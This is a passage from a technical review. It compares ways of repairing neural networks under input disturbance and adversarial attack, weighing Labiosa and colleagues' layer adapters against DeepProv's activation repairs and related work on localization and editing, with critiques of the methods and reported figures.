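One failed prediction is more telling. Two other scores, one based on the singular values of a layer's weights and the other on the size of its gradient, had matched adapter performance in three models. Before testing Qwen2.5, the researchers used these scores to predict that layers 8 to 11 would be best, but those layers were the worst.

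### Why the layers might resist repair

Labiosa and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call cascade disruption. Patching inserts exactly the right activity for one input, whereas an adapter has to learn a correction and apply it to every input, and any side effects pass through all the later layers. The researchers ran clean text through the adapted and original models and found no difference before the adapter, but a difference that persisted through the layers after it. The total difference was largest for the earliest adapters.

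This fits the near-zero effect of the deepest adapters, but it doesn't explain why adapters in the middle did more harm than the earliest ones. In Qwen2.5, the loss was 0.6 points for layers 0 to 4 and 7.8 points for layers 8 to 11.

The training itself may have done harm regardless of where the adapters were placed. Adapters in every layer lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8.1 to 14.1 points, about as much as on disturbed ones. The layer comparison may therefore show where this training does the least damage, not where a repair is possible. Training the same adapters on clean problems would give a baseline to subtract.

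Patching is also scored only on the problems the model fails, while adapters are scored on all the disturbed problems, including those the model already solves. Suppose a model fails 100 of 500 disturbed problems. An adapter that fixes 30 of these but breaks 40 of the other 400 lowers accuracy by 2 points. It would score 30% if only the failures counted, as they do for patching. This difference could explain some of the disagreement between patching and repair.

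### A gain that disappeared

Labiosa and colleagues first tested a repair in a way that could reward an adapter just for making answers shorter. The repair, a penalty that kept the adapted model's activity close to the original's, seemed to work, raising accuracy in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5 by 7.3 points. But the test cut off every answer after 100 tokens and marked unfinished ones wrong, so a model that needed 150 tokens to reach the right answer scored nothing.

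With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lost 3.5 points. A Qwen2.5 adapter trained without the penalty went from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5. In a direct comparison under the longer limit, adding the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 3.9 points, and the researchers dropped the penalty.

### DeepProv: repairing activations under attack

Repairs based on a comparison of normal and disturbed activity have been more successful in classifiers under attack. Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProv*, change a network's activations while it runs and leave its weights alone. Their method has four steps:

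1. Record which units are active, and how strongly, on ordinary and on attacked inputs. Store each record as a graph of units and connections.
2. Train a second network to tell the two kinds of graph apart, and find the units and connections it relies on most.
3. Propose an action for each suspicious unit. If it is active only under attack, set its output to zero. Otherwise, move its output towards a typical value for ordinary inputs.
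4. Test each action, and keep it only if the change in ordinary accuracy plus the average change in accuracy under attack is positive.

An action that lowers ordinary accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 10 scores 8. The method then applies the surviving actions together and drops those that lower the combined score. Moving each output all the way to its typical value worked best. The published formula for this move has a sign error. For an output of 1 and a typical value of 3, it gives −1 instead of the 3 described in the text.

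Ben Hmida and colleagues tested five networks: a small fully connected one for MNIST, a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and two malware detectors, called Cuckoo and Ember after their datasets. They used six attacks on the image networks, including FGSM, PGD and three attacks that do not need the network's gradients. They tested each malware detector against one attack, which adds features to a malicious program until the detector labels it harmless.

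| Network and attack | Accuracy before repair | Best single layer repaired | All layers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 5.30% | 63.70% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional network, PGD | 3.96% | 29.26% | 36.33% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, PGD | 7.15% | 60.73% | 63.29% |
| Cuckoo | 52.58% | 87.85% | 87.85% |
| Ember | 0.05% | 77.16% | 84.34% |

They report that repairing one layer raises accuracy under attack by about 55 points on average and provides about 85% of the gain from repairing all layers. In their detailed results, the best layer for each of the 20 combinations of network and attack provides an average of 83% of that gain, close to the reported 85%. But those layers raise accuracy by about 31 points on average, so the 55 must come from a narrower selection.

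They also state that early layers matter most. That holds for MNIST and the malware detectors, but in both CIFAR-10 networks the best layer was usually in the middle. On MNIST, "layer 0" only arranges the 784 pixels in a row. Repairing it cleans the image before the network processes it, so the gain isn't evidence of a fault in the network's weights.

The repairs reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly in most cases. ResNet-18 lost 1.9 to 3.5 points, even though the researchers had added a detector to limit the repairs to inputs that looked attacked.

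Some of the protection may be specific to the attack images used. On MNIST, repairs chosen for FGSM gave 73.84% accuracy under PGD, but repairs chosen for APGD-DLR, a stronger variant of PGD, gave only 6.19% under PGD. Ben Hmida and colleagues do not describe generating new attack images against the repaired networks. On ResNet-18 under PGD, accuracy was 35.20% with adversarial training alone, 63.29% with repairs alone and 45.20% with both. The 18-point drop when adversarial training was added to the repairs is another reason for caution, because one would not expect it if both defences made the network more robust.

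### What a successful repair says about the fault

DeepProv does not test whether the most sensitive layer is the best one to repair. It proposes actions in every layer and keeps those that work. One could measure how much the diagnosis contributes by proposing the same number of actions at random units, filtering them in the same way and testing the remaining actions on new images.

An experiment on a language model shows why this control matters. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) selected the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting these heads towards their average activity on true answers made the model more truthful, while similar shifts at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked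 as well as the selected ones. In another test, they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

Wang and Veitch suggest that the simple shifts favoured the selected heads because the selection and the shifts used the same activity statistics. DeepProv likewise uses the difference between ordinary and attacked activity both to find suspicious units and to decide how to change them.

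DeepProv's results show that repairing different layers can have much the same effect. On ResNet-18 under PGD, the gains from repairing each of the seven layers separately add up to 117 points, while repairing them all together gains 56. Layers can also depend on one another. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), an intervention on a 7-billion-parameter language model gained 89.3 points when it covered all layers, but 43.7, 4.3 and 0.5 points when it covered the first, middle and last thirds separately. The paper warns that such results show where an intervention works but not where the original failure begins.

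The same question came up earlier in work on editing facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in an edit's success, and that tracing where the model stored the fact explained only another 0.1%.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies are mostly consistent, because they test different kinds of repair. DeepProv moves activations back towards their normal values, so it is closer to patching than to training an adapter. Labiosa and colleagues also found that restoring activity worked, including in early layers, but that trained adapters failed.

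Other work supports this distinction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that the layers where activation patching restored a language model's answers largely overlapped with those where adding a fixed vector to the activations steered it best. Activation patching can therefore help choose where to edit activations, but it is a weaker guide to which weights to change. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a part that matters in activation patching may only collect or amplify signals from earlier parts. They instead copy a part's weights from a specialised model into the original and measure how much of the specialised behaviour appears.

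The kind of repair can't explain everything, however, since training early layers sometimes works well. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted a CIFAR-10 network to blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. Training only its first block beat training the whole network by almost 3 points. When the labels changed instead of the images, training the last layer worked best. Typos also disturb the input, so the early layers of a language model should have been good places for an adapter. But the image network only has to choose one label, while a language model writes a long solution in which early mistakes can build up.

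One could separate these explanations by applying three repairs to each layer of the same network: the exact clean activity for each input, the average clean activity, and a trained adapter. One would need to score all three on the same new inputs, counting the answers they fix separately from the answers they break. Random units and adapters trained on clean inputs would serve as controls. Running the experiment on both ResNet-18 and Llama-3, with random errors and with new attacks on each repaired network, would cover the remaining differences between the studies.

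If using average activity corrected answers in early layers where adapters failed, the kind of repair would explain the difference. If both repairs worked in ResNet-18 but failed in Llama-3, the network or its task would be the more likely cause. If randomly chosen units did as well as the selected ones, DeepProv's gains would come from testing many actions and keeping the best rather than from its diagnosis.
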